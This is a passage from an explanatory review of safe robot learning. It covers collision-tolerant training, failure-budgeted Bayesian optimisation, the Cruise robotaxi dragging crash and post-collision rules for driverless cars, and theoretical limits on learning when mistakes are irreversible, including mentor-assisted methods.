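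Going back two seconds helps only if the robot was still in a recoverable state then. A car that drives into a wall at constant speed, and can brake at 4 m/s², could still have stopped two seconds before the impact if it was travelling at less than 16 m/s. At 20 m/s, it was 40 m from the wall and needed 50 m to stop, so it would practise a collision that it couldn't avoid. The four-legged robot is much slower, with a speed limit of 1.7 m/s.

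In the hardest simulated rooms, the robot reached its goal in 90 percent of trials, against 83 percent for a version trained without these restarts. Collisions fell from 8 to 5 percent of trials. In easy rooms, both versions always succeeded. The figures come from three test runs of 100 trials each, so their reported spread doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Wang and colleagues' robot has to continue from wherever its mistake leaves it, which a real robot can also do if it can get free. Nobody can return a real robot to where it was two seconds before a crash, moving at its original speed. Chen and colleagues' training also used 197 million steps, or about 45 days of movement for one robot, which 2,048 simulated robots completed in about an hour.

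The robot still hit things in the real world after training. With the better of two sensors, it collided in one of ten trials in each of three settings, and in two of ten when a pedestrian crossed its path. Chen and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot reaches the goal, even after a collision. In the cluttered room, for example, the robot had a 100 percent success rate and a 10 percent collision rate. On Wang and colleagues' stricter measure, the success rate would have been 90 percent.

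### A fixed number of failures

Engineers tuning a controller can often run only a few dozen trials on a real machine. They commonly use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review, classifies problems by when the machine may break a limit. In constrained optimisation only the final settings have to respect the limit, while in safe optimisation every trial does. The review also describes an intermediate case in which a limited number of failures is allowed.

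Like SafeMDP, safe optimisation expands outwards from a known safe start, so it can miss better settings on the far side of unsafe ones. A method that may fail can jump across that gap. (Safe methods can fail too. Stenger and colleagues note that most applications choose the width of the safety margin by rule of thumb, which often invalidates the guarantee, and they cite a case in which badly chosen model parameters led to violations.)

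Some trials fail without producing a measurement, for example when a robot falls or its motors shut down. Stenger and colleagues call this a crash constraint. A common solution is to give the failed trial a bad score, but the score is hard to choose. The Gaussian process is built on the assumption that similar settings give similar results, so an extreme score next to a good one distorts its predictions.

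*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) uses one model for performance and another for a quantity related to the failure, such as motor current. After a successful trial, both models get a measurement. After a failure, the second model gets only the fact that the quantity was above some threshold, and the performance model gets nothing, so no score has to be invented for the failed trial. The method estimates the threshold from the data and favours settings that seem likely to perform well and stay below it.

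They tested this on Solo, a light four-legged robot learning to jump as high as possible. A high jump needs a lot of current, but too much makes the motors shut down, and the robot then crashes on landing. The method tuned four settings over 50 trials. The best jump, found in trial 26, raised the robot's body to 0.784 m, and ten repetitions gave almost the same height. Earlier manual tuning had reached 0.65 m, so the new jump was 34 percent higher when measured from the resting height of 0.25 m.

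The best jump drew a total of about 104 A, and the method estimated that the robot would fail above about 112 A. The robot failed at least ten times with settings close to the best ones. A limit of 90 A, set to protect the robot, would have ruled out that jump. This is probably the clearest case here of a real robot gaining from failures, though it comes from a single learning run on a robot that could survive the falls.

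### How the remaining budget changes the risk

The method for crash constraints doesn't account for how many failures are allowed. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) adds this limit. An excursion is a region where a function passes a chosen level, and the algorithm looks for settings where performance is likely to cross the estimated best value. Before each trial, it sets a required probability of success, ρ. If ρ is above 0.5, it chooses only from settings that meet the requirement. Otherwise it may also try settings far from any known safe ones, although it still favors those more likely to succeed.

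After each trial, ρ changes according to the number of failures left, *b*, and the number of trials left, *n*. The calculation uses *z*, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ. The update is

*z*<sub>new</sub> = *z* + (*z*<sub>safe</sub> − *z*) · *F*/*b* + (*z*<sub>risk</sub> − *z*) · *b*/(2*n*),

where *F* is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it didn't. The values *z*<sub>safe</sub> and *z*<sub>risk</sub> correspond to success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A failure therefore makes the search more cautious, especially if few failures are left, while unused failures make it bolder as the trials run out. The table shows what happens when ρ starts at 0.50.

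| Result of the last trial | Failures left | Trials left | New ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Success | 5 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Failure | 5 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Failure | 1 | 50 | 0.99 |

Once the budget is used up, ρ stays at 0.99. Failures can still exceed the budget, because 50 further trials at a 1 percent risk each would carry about a 39 percent chance of at least one more failure.

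With 10 failures allowed in 100 trials on a standard six-dimensional test function, the method averaged 90 safe trials, compared with 61 and 68 for two methods that ignore the failure limit. Its average distance from the best possible value was 0.09, compared with 0.14 and 0.33. The difference between 0.09 and 0.14 could be due to chance, because results varied widely across the 50 runs of each method. The method also found a better controller for a simulated cart-pole, but Marco and colleagues didn't test the method on a physical robot.

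The rule assigns no value to failures left unused in the budget, so it lowers ρ to 0.01 when more failures than trials remain. That makes sense for drill bits, one of Marco and colleagues' examples, but it would be a bad rule for a robot whose failures can injure someone, since avoiding an injury is worthwhile even if the budget allows one. Wang and colleagues' robot can't plan to use up its budget, because its learning algorithm treats every collision as the end of the episode.

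### Wear and bystanders

Collisions wear out a real robot but not a simulated one, and there can be many of them even with a small collision budget. At ten decisions a second, Wang and colleagues' training with *K* = 2 would involve 231 collisions in about an hour and a half. If each collision had a 1 percent chance of breaking something, a robot would need about two repairs, or about 56 with *K* = 50.

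Wear can also make earlier data less useful. Stenger and colleagues give worn actuators as an example of a problem whose best solution changes over time, which makes old measurements misleading. A robot with a bent wheel no longer moves as it did in earlier trials. Crashing is therefore most attractive when the part that takes the impact is cheap and doesn't affect how the robot moves, like a bumper, and much less so when it is a leg or a camera mount.

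The risk to bystanders is a stronger objection, because people can't be replaced like a hull. A drone that flies in a random direction until its accelerometer registers an impact will hit a person as readily as a wall. Slow collisions do less harm, but Kahn and colleagues' robot is slow only where its networks are uncertain. If it has trained many times in an empty corridor, that uncertainty may be low there, and the robot may be at full speed when someone steps out of a door. It seems right to keep people out of any space where a robot is allowed to crash, and to collect data about people some other way.

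### Keeping contact expensive

A robot that may continue after a collision could learn that pushing through a chair is quicker than driving round it. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.99. If the robot pushes past the chair, it reaches the goal in 20 steps, which is worth 8.2 now. The detour takes 100 steps and is worth 3.7. If the algorithm counts what happens after the contact, a collision penalty of 2 leaves the shortcut worth 6.2, and the robot learns to hit the chair. The penalty has to exceed 4.5, the advantage of the shortcut. In general it must satisfy

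penalty > value of continuing after the contact − value of the best route without contact,

with both values discounted to the moment of decision. The advantage differs from place to place, so a penalty that works in one room may be too small in another. If there is no other route, any penalty below 8.2 makes pushing through worthwhile.

Local termination removes this problem. The robot gets no reward for reaching the goal after a collision, so the shortcut is worth −2 and the detour is better. But the robot may then learn to crash just to end the episode. If the designer deducts 0.2 per step to make the robot hurry, a robot with no way to its goal can expect to lose up to 20, so it would do better to crash at once for a penalty of 10. With local termination, the collision penalty therefore has to be larger than the most the robot could lose by continuing without contact. Chen and colleagues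 deduct 100 when an episode ends, which they say stops the robot from exploiting repeated collisions.

The two simulation studies give some evidence that tolerating collisions in training needn't make a robot collision-prone. Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded more often when a single contact meant failure, and Chen and colleagues' restarts lowered the collision rate. But Wang and colleagues varied only the budget and the filter, not how they stored collisions, so the support for local termination comes mainly from the argument about values.

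The penalty also has to be larger for hard contacts than for light ones while still discouraging light ones. Kahn and colleagues penalize a collision at 0.1 m/s only 1/144 as much as one at 1.2 m/s, so the robot has little incentive to avoid slow collisions. Chen and colleagues add a fixed amount to the penalty so that it stays substantial at low speeds. For a body part with a weight of 1 on a robot that isn't turning, their penalty is 4 · (1 + 4*v*²), which rises from 4 for the slowest contact to 40 at 1.5 m/s. Neither formula depends on what the robot hits, so the designer would still need a separate rule for collisions with people.

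## When does the recovery itself cause harm?

A robot has to work out whether it hit a person or a chair before it recovers, because the two need different recovery behaviours. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. Its software classed the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over with her underneath it.

### The Cruise crash

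*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the legal and technical reports that Cruise commissioned on the crash into one timeline. The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A pedestrian then started crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The taxi's software predicted she would be out of its way in time, and the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. She got across that lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

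She ended up back in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. The taxi was going 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), so it needed to slow by about 5 m/s every second to stop in that distance. According to the technical report, it could have avoided her even allowing for the delay in its brakes, so it was still in a recoverable state. But the software sent its braking command about half a second later, too late to slow the taxi by more than 0.5 mph before the impact.

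| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi's video and sound |
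| 5.8 s | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, with a tyre on at least one of her legs |

The taxi stopped for only about 1/20 of a second before it moved again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s), and might have gone on for as much as 100 feet if wheel slip hadn't stopped it early. Its software never recognised that someone was underneath.

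She survived with severe injuries. Koopman considers it beyond doubt that the pull-over made them much worse.

A month later, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems because of how they behaved after a collision. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 100 million miles a year would therefore have one to ten such collisions annually.

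Cruise also stated that with its updated software the taxi would have remained stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator's closing summary, quotes that statement but doesn't describe any agency test of it. By then Cruise had ceased operating, and none of its software was running on public roads.

### A manoeuvre based on the wrong picture

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The taxi would often pull over out of traffic, and in other cases it would stay where it was. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the taxi's side, because nobody is in front of the wheels and a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard.

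The manoeuvre therefore relied on the software having a correct picture of the situation after the impact. But the taxi's own body blocked much of its laser scanners' view of the area where the impact happened. The software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. After the impact, a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

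Checking the route before moving wouldn't have helped if the check used the same mistaken model of the car's surroundings. A shield, for example, would have approved the pull-over because its simulation would have included nobody under the car.

The taxi could have waited, unlike Hermeler and colleagues' drone, which had to keep flying despite a wrong speed estimate. Waiting made sense because the taxi's software had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away and then lost her just before an impact. In Koopman's view, a car shouldn't move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian and cyclist is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

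Zoox, another driverless taxi company, had a similar but less serious case in San Francisco on May 8, 2025. An e-scooter rider ran into one of its stationary robotaxis and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move, but didn't touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), below 0.5 m/s the software could lose track of a person lying in certain positions right next to the car. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles. The cars had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but an alert protects a fallen rider only if the car stays still until someone responds.

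### What the crash can't show about learned recovery

Before the collision in the Cruise crash, a learned model predicted that the pedestrian would clear the taxi's lane. Cruise didn't state in its recall report whether the part of the software that chose the response to the collision was also learned or was written by hand, so the crash isn't evidence that learned recovery policies are more or less dangerous than programmed ones.

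Replacing that part with a learned policy wouldn't have removed the fault if the policy had received the same "side impact" label as input. A policy with access to the raw signals might have learned to stop when a wheel was spinning and the side camera showed an unexplained shape. But it would have needed examples, and people trapped under cars are rare in driving data. A simulator could supply those examples only if it reproduced the sensors' failures to detect things at close range.

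A robot trained with Wang and colleagues' method gets no penalty for harm it does while moving clear of an obstacle, because it never learns from that step.

### Minimal risk condition

The taxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, a document by the standards body SAE International that defines terms and levels of driving automation. A driverless car is meant to reach this condition when it can't safely continue, typically by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on its hazard lights.

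Koopman objects that the term "minimal risk condition" implies more than its definition requires. J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't the lowest available, and the document states that safety is outside its scope. A car stopped in its lane and a car stopped at the kerb can both qualify, so the definition doesn't help in choosing between them. The Cruise taxi had already stopped when it started moving again to find a better place to stop.

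Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a car that halts in a junction might qualify. He also regrets that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition". The more modest name would address part of Koopman's objection but wouldn't make the stop any safer. The new term already appears in a May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a fallback to a mitigated risk condition in part of a UN text.

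### A car that stayed where it was

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the taxi stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision and did not pull over straight away. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb.

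A Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to move to the kerb. Like Cruise's taxi, it ended up at the side of the road, but it moved only after a person became involved.

This was a much easier case for both the software and the employee. The girl had walked away from the car, while the woman in San Francisco was hidden beneath it. The collision was also slower, if Waymo's figure of under 6 mph is right (the NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed). The comparison shows that a driverless car can wait for a person before it moves, but not that Waymo's software would have detected someone underneath. As of September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause.

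### When staying put does harm

A stationary car can cause harm too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes several cases in which stopped driverless cars obstructed other traffic. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it away. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in front of buses and trams.

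About ten Cruise robotaxis also stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in August 2023, less than two months before the Cruise crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged designs that move a car out of traffic quickly. If so, an attempt to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic contributed to a worse problem with fallback behaviour.

Most of the stops in the collection didn't follow a collision, and Tandon and colleagues don't give rates. Their cases therefore show that stopping can be unsafe, but not how often staying put after hitting someone increases the harm. They cite a pedestrian pinned under a tyre as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm. In the Cruise crash, though, the car caused the extra harm by moving. Although a tyre was on the woman's leg, the emergency crew asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still until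 they could free her.

### What should decide between staying and moving

Moving at once is the better choice only if

*p* · *M* < *q* · *S*,

where *p* is the probability that someone is under or against the car, *M* is the harm that moving would do to them, *q* is the probability that waiting leads to another accident or a serious delay, and *S* is the harm from that.

The first step is to establish what the car hit. Suppose that, after an unexplained impact near a pedestrian, there is a 20 percent chance that someone is under the car. If the sensors would detect a person there only one time in ten, and they detect nobody, the probability falls to about 18 percent. If they would detect the person 99 times in 100, it falls to about 0.25 percent. (Both figures assume no false alarms.) A clear reading is therefore weak evidence that nobody is there if the sensors can't detect much under the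 car.

How long the car should wait depends on how dangerous the spot is. Suppose *M* and *S* are equal. On a quiet street, the chance that waiting half a minute leads to a serious second accident might be one in 10,000, so the car should stay put even with the better sensors. If it has stopped just over the crest of a hill on a fast road at night, the chance might be 2 percent, and the car should move only if it has the better sensors. On a railway crossing with a train approaching, *q* is close to 1, and almost any driver would move.

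If there is time, a person can check the scene before the car moves again. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the taxi first stopped. They could see the pedestrian on the bonnet and hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have delayed traffic very little. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

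But remote staff may be unavailable. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. In a statement quoted by Smith, Waymo said its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that some replies came late, which added to the congestion. Smith points out that a wider failure of wireless networks could have cut the cars off from help.

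Remote staff can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee to say whether the bus's signals were on. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt. An employee looking at video from a car that has just hit someone can make a similar mistake, particularly if the cameras don't show the space under the car. The employee needs the footage from before the impact as well as the live view, and should be able to leave the car where it is if neither shows whether someone is underneath.

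It therefore seems right for a car to stay put by default after any impact that might have involved a person, unless the place itself is immediately dangerous. If remote staff don't answer, the car should keep waiting, for someone at the scene if necessary. In the Cruise crash, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact. Blocking a lane for that long does some harm, but far less than dragging someone along the road. A car that has stopped because it can't interpret a dark traffic light has much less reason to stay in the lane if it has hit nothing and can see that its path is clear. A cautious rule for collisions therefore needn't produce more traffic jams like the one in North Beach.

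### What the rules require after a crash

International rules are new and still rather general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. An earlier draft, summarised by the law firm Sidley in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), said the system "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it can't avoid, but set no measurable performance thresholds. Proposed guidance on how cars should respond to police and other road-safety officials, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), includes "stop after collision" and "move out of way" as example instructions. Someone at the scene could then decide whether the car should stay or move, provided the car or its remote staff can understand the instruction.

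California imposes more specific duties on companies. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the state's new emergency-response provisions to July 1, 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area when emergency officials tell them to, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. These duties address the blocked ambulance in Austin better than the Cruise crash, in which the harmful manoeuvre ended nine seconds after the impact, long before any first responder could have called.

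In the United States, an NHTSA standing order also requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the same day and, according to NHTSA, filed its required report five days later. Such reports help regulators judge a recovery behaviour only if they cover what the car did after the impact. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA and first included it in its 30-day report, filed the same day it submitted the recall.

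## What can be guaranteed when a mistake is final?

Careful driving afterwards could not make up for the injuries that the Cruise taxi caused by pulling over. A robot that may face mistakes of this kind can't learn safely by trial alone, and Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a high reward at every step forever and the other to a low reward, and neither can be undone. The learner can't tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand.

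Suppose a rover has to leave its landing platform by one of two identical ramps. One leads to a plain, where it earns 1 per step, and the other to a crater it can't leave, where it earns 0. Any algorithm takes the left ramp with some probability *p*, which is the same whether that ramp is good or bad, because the rover has seen the same things in both cases. Over the next *T* steps, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) · *T* if the left ramp is good and *p* · *T* if it is bad. These losses add up to *T*, so in at least one case the rover loses half or more of what it could have earned. More data can't help, because the rover gets its first informative observation only by taking a ramp, and by then it may already be in the crater.

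The rover could stay on the platform, where it is safe. But if it earns 0.5 per step there, it does no better than it would by guessing, and it loses 0.5 per step compared with a rover on the plain. A designer who only wants to keep the rover out of the crater can leave it parked. Without further information, nobody can guarantee both safety and a good reward.

### Agents that try everything

One response is to require only that the learner eventually do well from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents held to this requirement in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall,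 averaged over time, approaches zero. A rover stuck in a crater therefore meets either standard.

Even this modest goal is dangerous. The theorem assumes that the agent's true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum possible. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' word, incapacitated. The slightly weaker conclusion for weakly optimal agents is that either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop taking up a steady share of the agent's time.

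The proof relies on the fact that an agent can never rule out a large reward from repeating an action that has so far gained it nothing. Suppose a robot has driven along a narrow ledge 50 times without reward. There is a computable environment that matches everything the robot has seen so far, but in which the 51st drive brings the maximum reward for ever. If the robot never tried again, it would fall short of the optimum in that environment, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every unrewarded drive, so it has to keep trying without end. If each drive carries the same small risk of a fatal fall, the robot is certain to fall eventually.

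This doesn't mean that an ordinary robot will explore until it breaks. The theorem covers agents that must become optimal in every computable environment, including the one with a paradise at the end of the 51st drive. The designers of a robot vacuum can rule that environment out, and they can also switch off exploration before they sell the robot. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no date, so the owner may scrap the robot long before. Losing access to an event can also be harmless. If someone bricks up the door to the stairs, a fall down them becomes inaccessible, and the robot can still clean the floor. (Cohen and colleagues themselves say that "incapacitated" would be the wrong word for a chess program that can't destroy itself.)

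They take their result to mean that safe exploration is a fundamental problem and won't go away as AI improves. I would conclude only that eventual optimality in every environment is the wrong goal for a machine that can break.

An agent that gives up this goal can stop exploring at a sensible point. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a normalized expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops. When it stops depends on its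 initial beliefs, which the designer has to get right.

### Knowing the danger beforehand

A single photograph from orbit showing the crater would solve the rover's problem by providing knowledge from outside. Invariant safe sets, backup controllers and lists of forbidden actions also bring in outside knowledge. Someone must have that knowledge, and it must be correct for the place where the robot works.

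Methods that learn a safety constraint from experience need periodic resets and a safe policy to start from. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adds that this policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin and that the learner must observe the safety costs.

The learner can experiment within the gap between the limit and the known policy's collision rate. If the limit is 0.1 collisions a day and the known policy causes 0.02, the learner can try policies that cause somewhat more collisions. But if the limit is zero, no policy can be below it, because the expected number of collisions can't be negative. These methods therefore don't suit a failure that must never happen. Another problem is that a robot can't directly observe its risk of crashing. When it gets through a doorway, it can detect that it didn't crash, but not that it had a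 2 percent chance of crashing.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists. The difficulty is getting it into the machine. A rule like "Keep 30 cm away from any drop" is easy to program, but an experienced driver who can tell which sand will hold a rover may be unable to write down how they can tell.

### Practising where mistakes are cheap

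Falls in a simulator do no damage, but the rover can learn there which ramp to take only if the programmer knew which ramp leads to the crater. A simulator is prior knowledge in a form a learner can practise on. It is most useful when people know the physics but can't work out by hand what to do, as with a humanoid that has started to fall.

Kosoy objects that a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world, which would be unacceptable in cases such as spacecraft and surgery. How much this objection matters depends on the robot. An arm that sorts identical parts in a cage will rarely encounter anything its designers left out of the simulation, whereas a delivery robot may encounter a new kind of roadworks every week.

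Recordings of earlier mistakes are another substitute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method that uses the order in which states occur. If rovers are often in the crater after being on the plain, but never on the plain after being in the crater, the learner infers that there is no way out of the crater. The method has no regret guarantee, and the recordings must include rovers that fell in.

Cohen and colleagues compare safe training with raising a child. Parents try to arrange their child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to recognise the dangers that aren't worth testing. A robot could learn about walls from slow bumps. This works only if the small accidents resemble the large ones, and a robot trained only on a level floor learns nothing about stairs. Plaut and colleagues would also like to study how robots with no one to ask could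 learn from bad but survivable experiences, but their current theory doesn't cover this.

### What a mentor adds

Plaut and colleagues let the robot ask for help instead. At each step, the robot observes its state and decides whether to consult a mentor. If it does, the mentor shows it what they would do in that state before it acts. The robot is never reset and never observes its rewards. There may be infinitely many states, and some moves may be irreversible.

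Like Jaksch and colleagues, they measure regret over separate runs from the same start, but compare the robot with the mentor instead of the best policy. They aim for both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than time.

The guarantee needs two assumptions beyond access to a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy could be anything, a learner that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one.

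The first assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than *x*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a long gap and drives on for a short one. Even with these rules, an opponent could cause endless mistakes by always presenting a gap in the middle of the range still in doubt. The theorem therefore also requires either some randomness in the states or a class that is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

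The second assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. If *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in state *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the mentor's action there, then for any two states *s* and *s′*

|*P*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *P*(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* · (distance between *s* and *s′*).

At the top of a staircase, *L* has to be large. If moving 2 cm turns a safe action into a fatal one, *L* is at least 50 per metre. A better description of the state can reduce *L*. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose risk jumps when it grows beyond 3 mm. A good description would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as quite different. The robot must be able to measure how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state in which it asked for help, but it doesn't have to know *L* or the description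 itself.

### From copying the mentor to a guarantee

The proof turns an easy learning problem into the hard one in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions. Suppose a robot's state is a single number between 0 and 1, the robot makes a million decisions, *L* is 0.1, and the class of possible mentor policies has a Littlestone dimension of 5.

In the easy problem, the robot predicts what the mentor would do and then learns the right answer every time. A classical algorithm makes at most 5 mistakes. In the first reduction, the robot asks only at random moments, on average *k* times in *T* steps, and learns only from those answers. Because it corrects itself less often, the limit on its expected mistakes rises by a factor of *T*/*k*, to 158 when *k* = 31,623.

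Any of the 158 mistakes might be fatal, so in the second reduction the robot checks each action before taking it. It acts on its own only if it has a record of the mentor choosing the same action in a state within a distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows and records the answer. A mistake that passes this check adds at most *L* · ε to the risk of catastrophe. With *L* = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the 158 mistakes add at most 158 × 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.6 percent, over the whole million steps. For longer runs, the designer chooses a larger *k* and a smaller ε, and the total added risk shrinks towards zero. An ordinary regret bound guarantees only that the average regret per step shrinks.

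A robot can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, like the parked rover. The third reduction shows that a robot running the unchanged algorithm also earns a good reward. The robot never observes the risks, so the limit on added risk holds for every definition of "catastrophe" that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use definitions that capture the chance of ending up in a given set of states to show that the robot must reach roughly the same states as the mentor, with roughly the same probabilities. They then split the regret into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from acting worse in the states the robot reaches. These total at most *T* + 1 times the added risk, or about 15,800 out of a possible million in the example.

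### The cost of dimension

If *n* numbers describe the state, the limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow in proportion to *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, with an extra logarithmic factor in the limit on regret. Ignoring constants, the table gives this power of *T* for a million steps and the average time between questions if the robot makes ten decisions a second.

| Numbers describing the state | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Time between questions |
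|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2 s |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 0.19 s |

The robot asks less often as it gains experience, but the rate falls extremely slowly when *n* is large. With one number, the robot needs 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, to get down to one question every ten steps. With ten numbers, this takes 10<sup>22</sup> steps, or about 32 trillion years. An arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers for its positions and speeds.

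This is because the robot has to collect advice all over the space of possible states. Halving ε doubles the number of places to ask about if *n* is 1, and multiplies it by 1,024 if *n* is 10. Irreversible mistakes don't seem to be the cause, because, as Plaut and colleagues note, an earlier regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, and it is for problems with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that recorded demonstrations could replace many of the questions.

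### Other ways of using help

Kosoy's learner needs to ask far fewer questions but requires much more prior knowledge. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. The learner takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken it under every hypothesis still on the list; otherwise the advisor acts. The learner's actions are safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the advisor never takes an action that does lasting damage.

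The advisor must also take the best action with at least some small probability. The learner can then do better than the advisor and approach the best possible reward, whereas Plaut and colleagues only guarantee that their robot will approach the mentor's reward. When γ = 0.9999, about 10,000 steps matter, and Kosoy's bounds are on the order of 1,000 units of lost reward and 10 delegated actions, ignoring constant factors. But those constants grow steeply with the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, the worst-case bound on regret becomes informative only when about a million steps matter, and with 100 hypotheses, only when about a trillion steps matter.

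In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner proposes a policy and is shown what would happen if it followed that policy from its current state. For a large class of worlds with irreversible moves, its regret grows like √*T*, and it needs a number of simulated steps that grows only like log *T*. For a million steps, √*T* is 1,000 and log *T* is about 14, again ignoring constants. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that both regret and the number of simulated steps can grow in proportion to *T* in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. For a physical robot, previewing a policy that ends in the crater also requires a spare rover or an accurate simulator.

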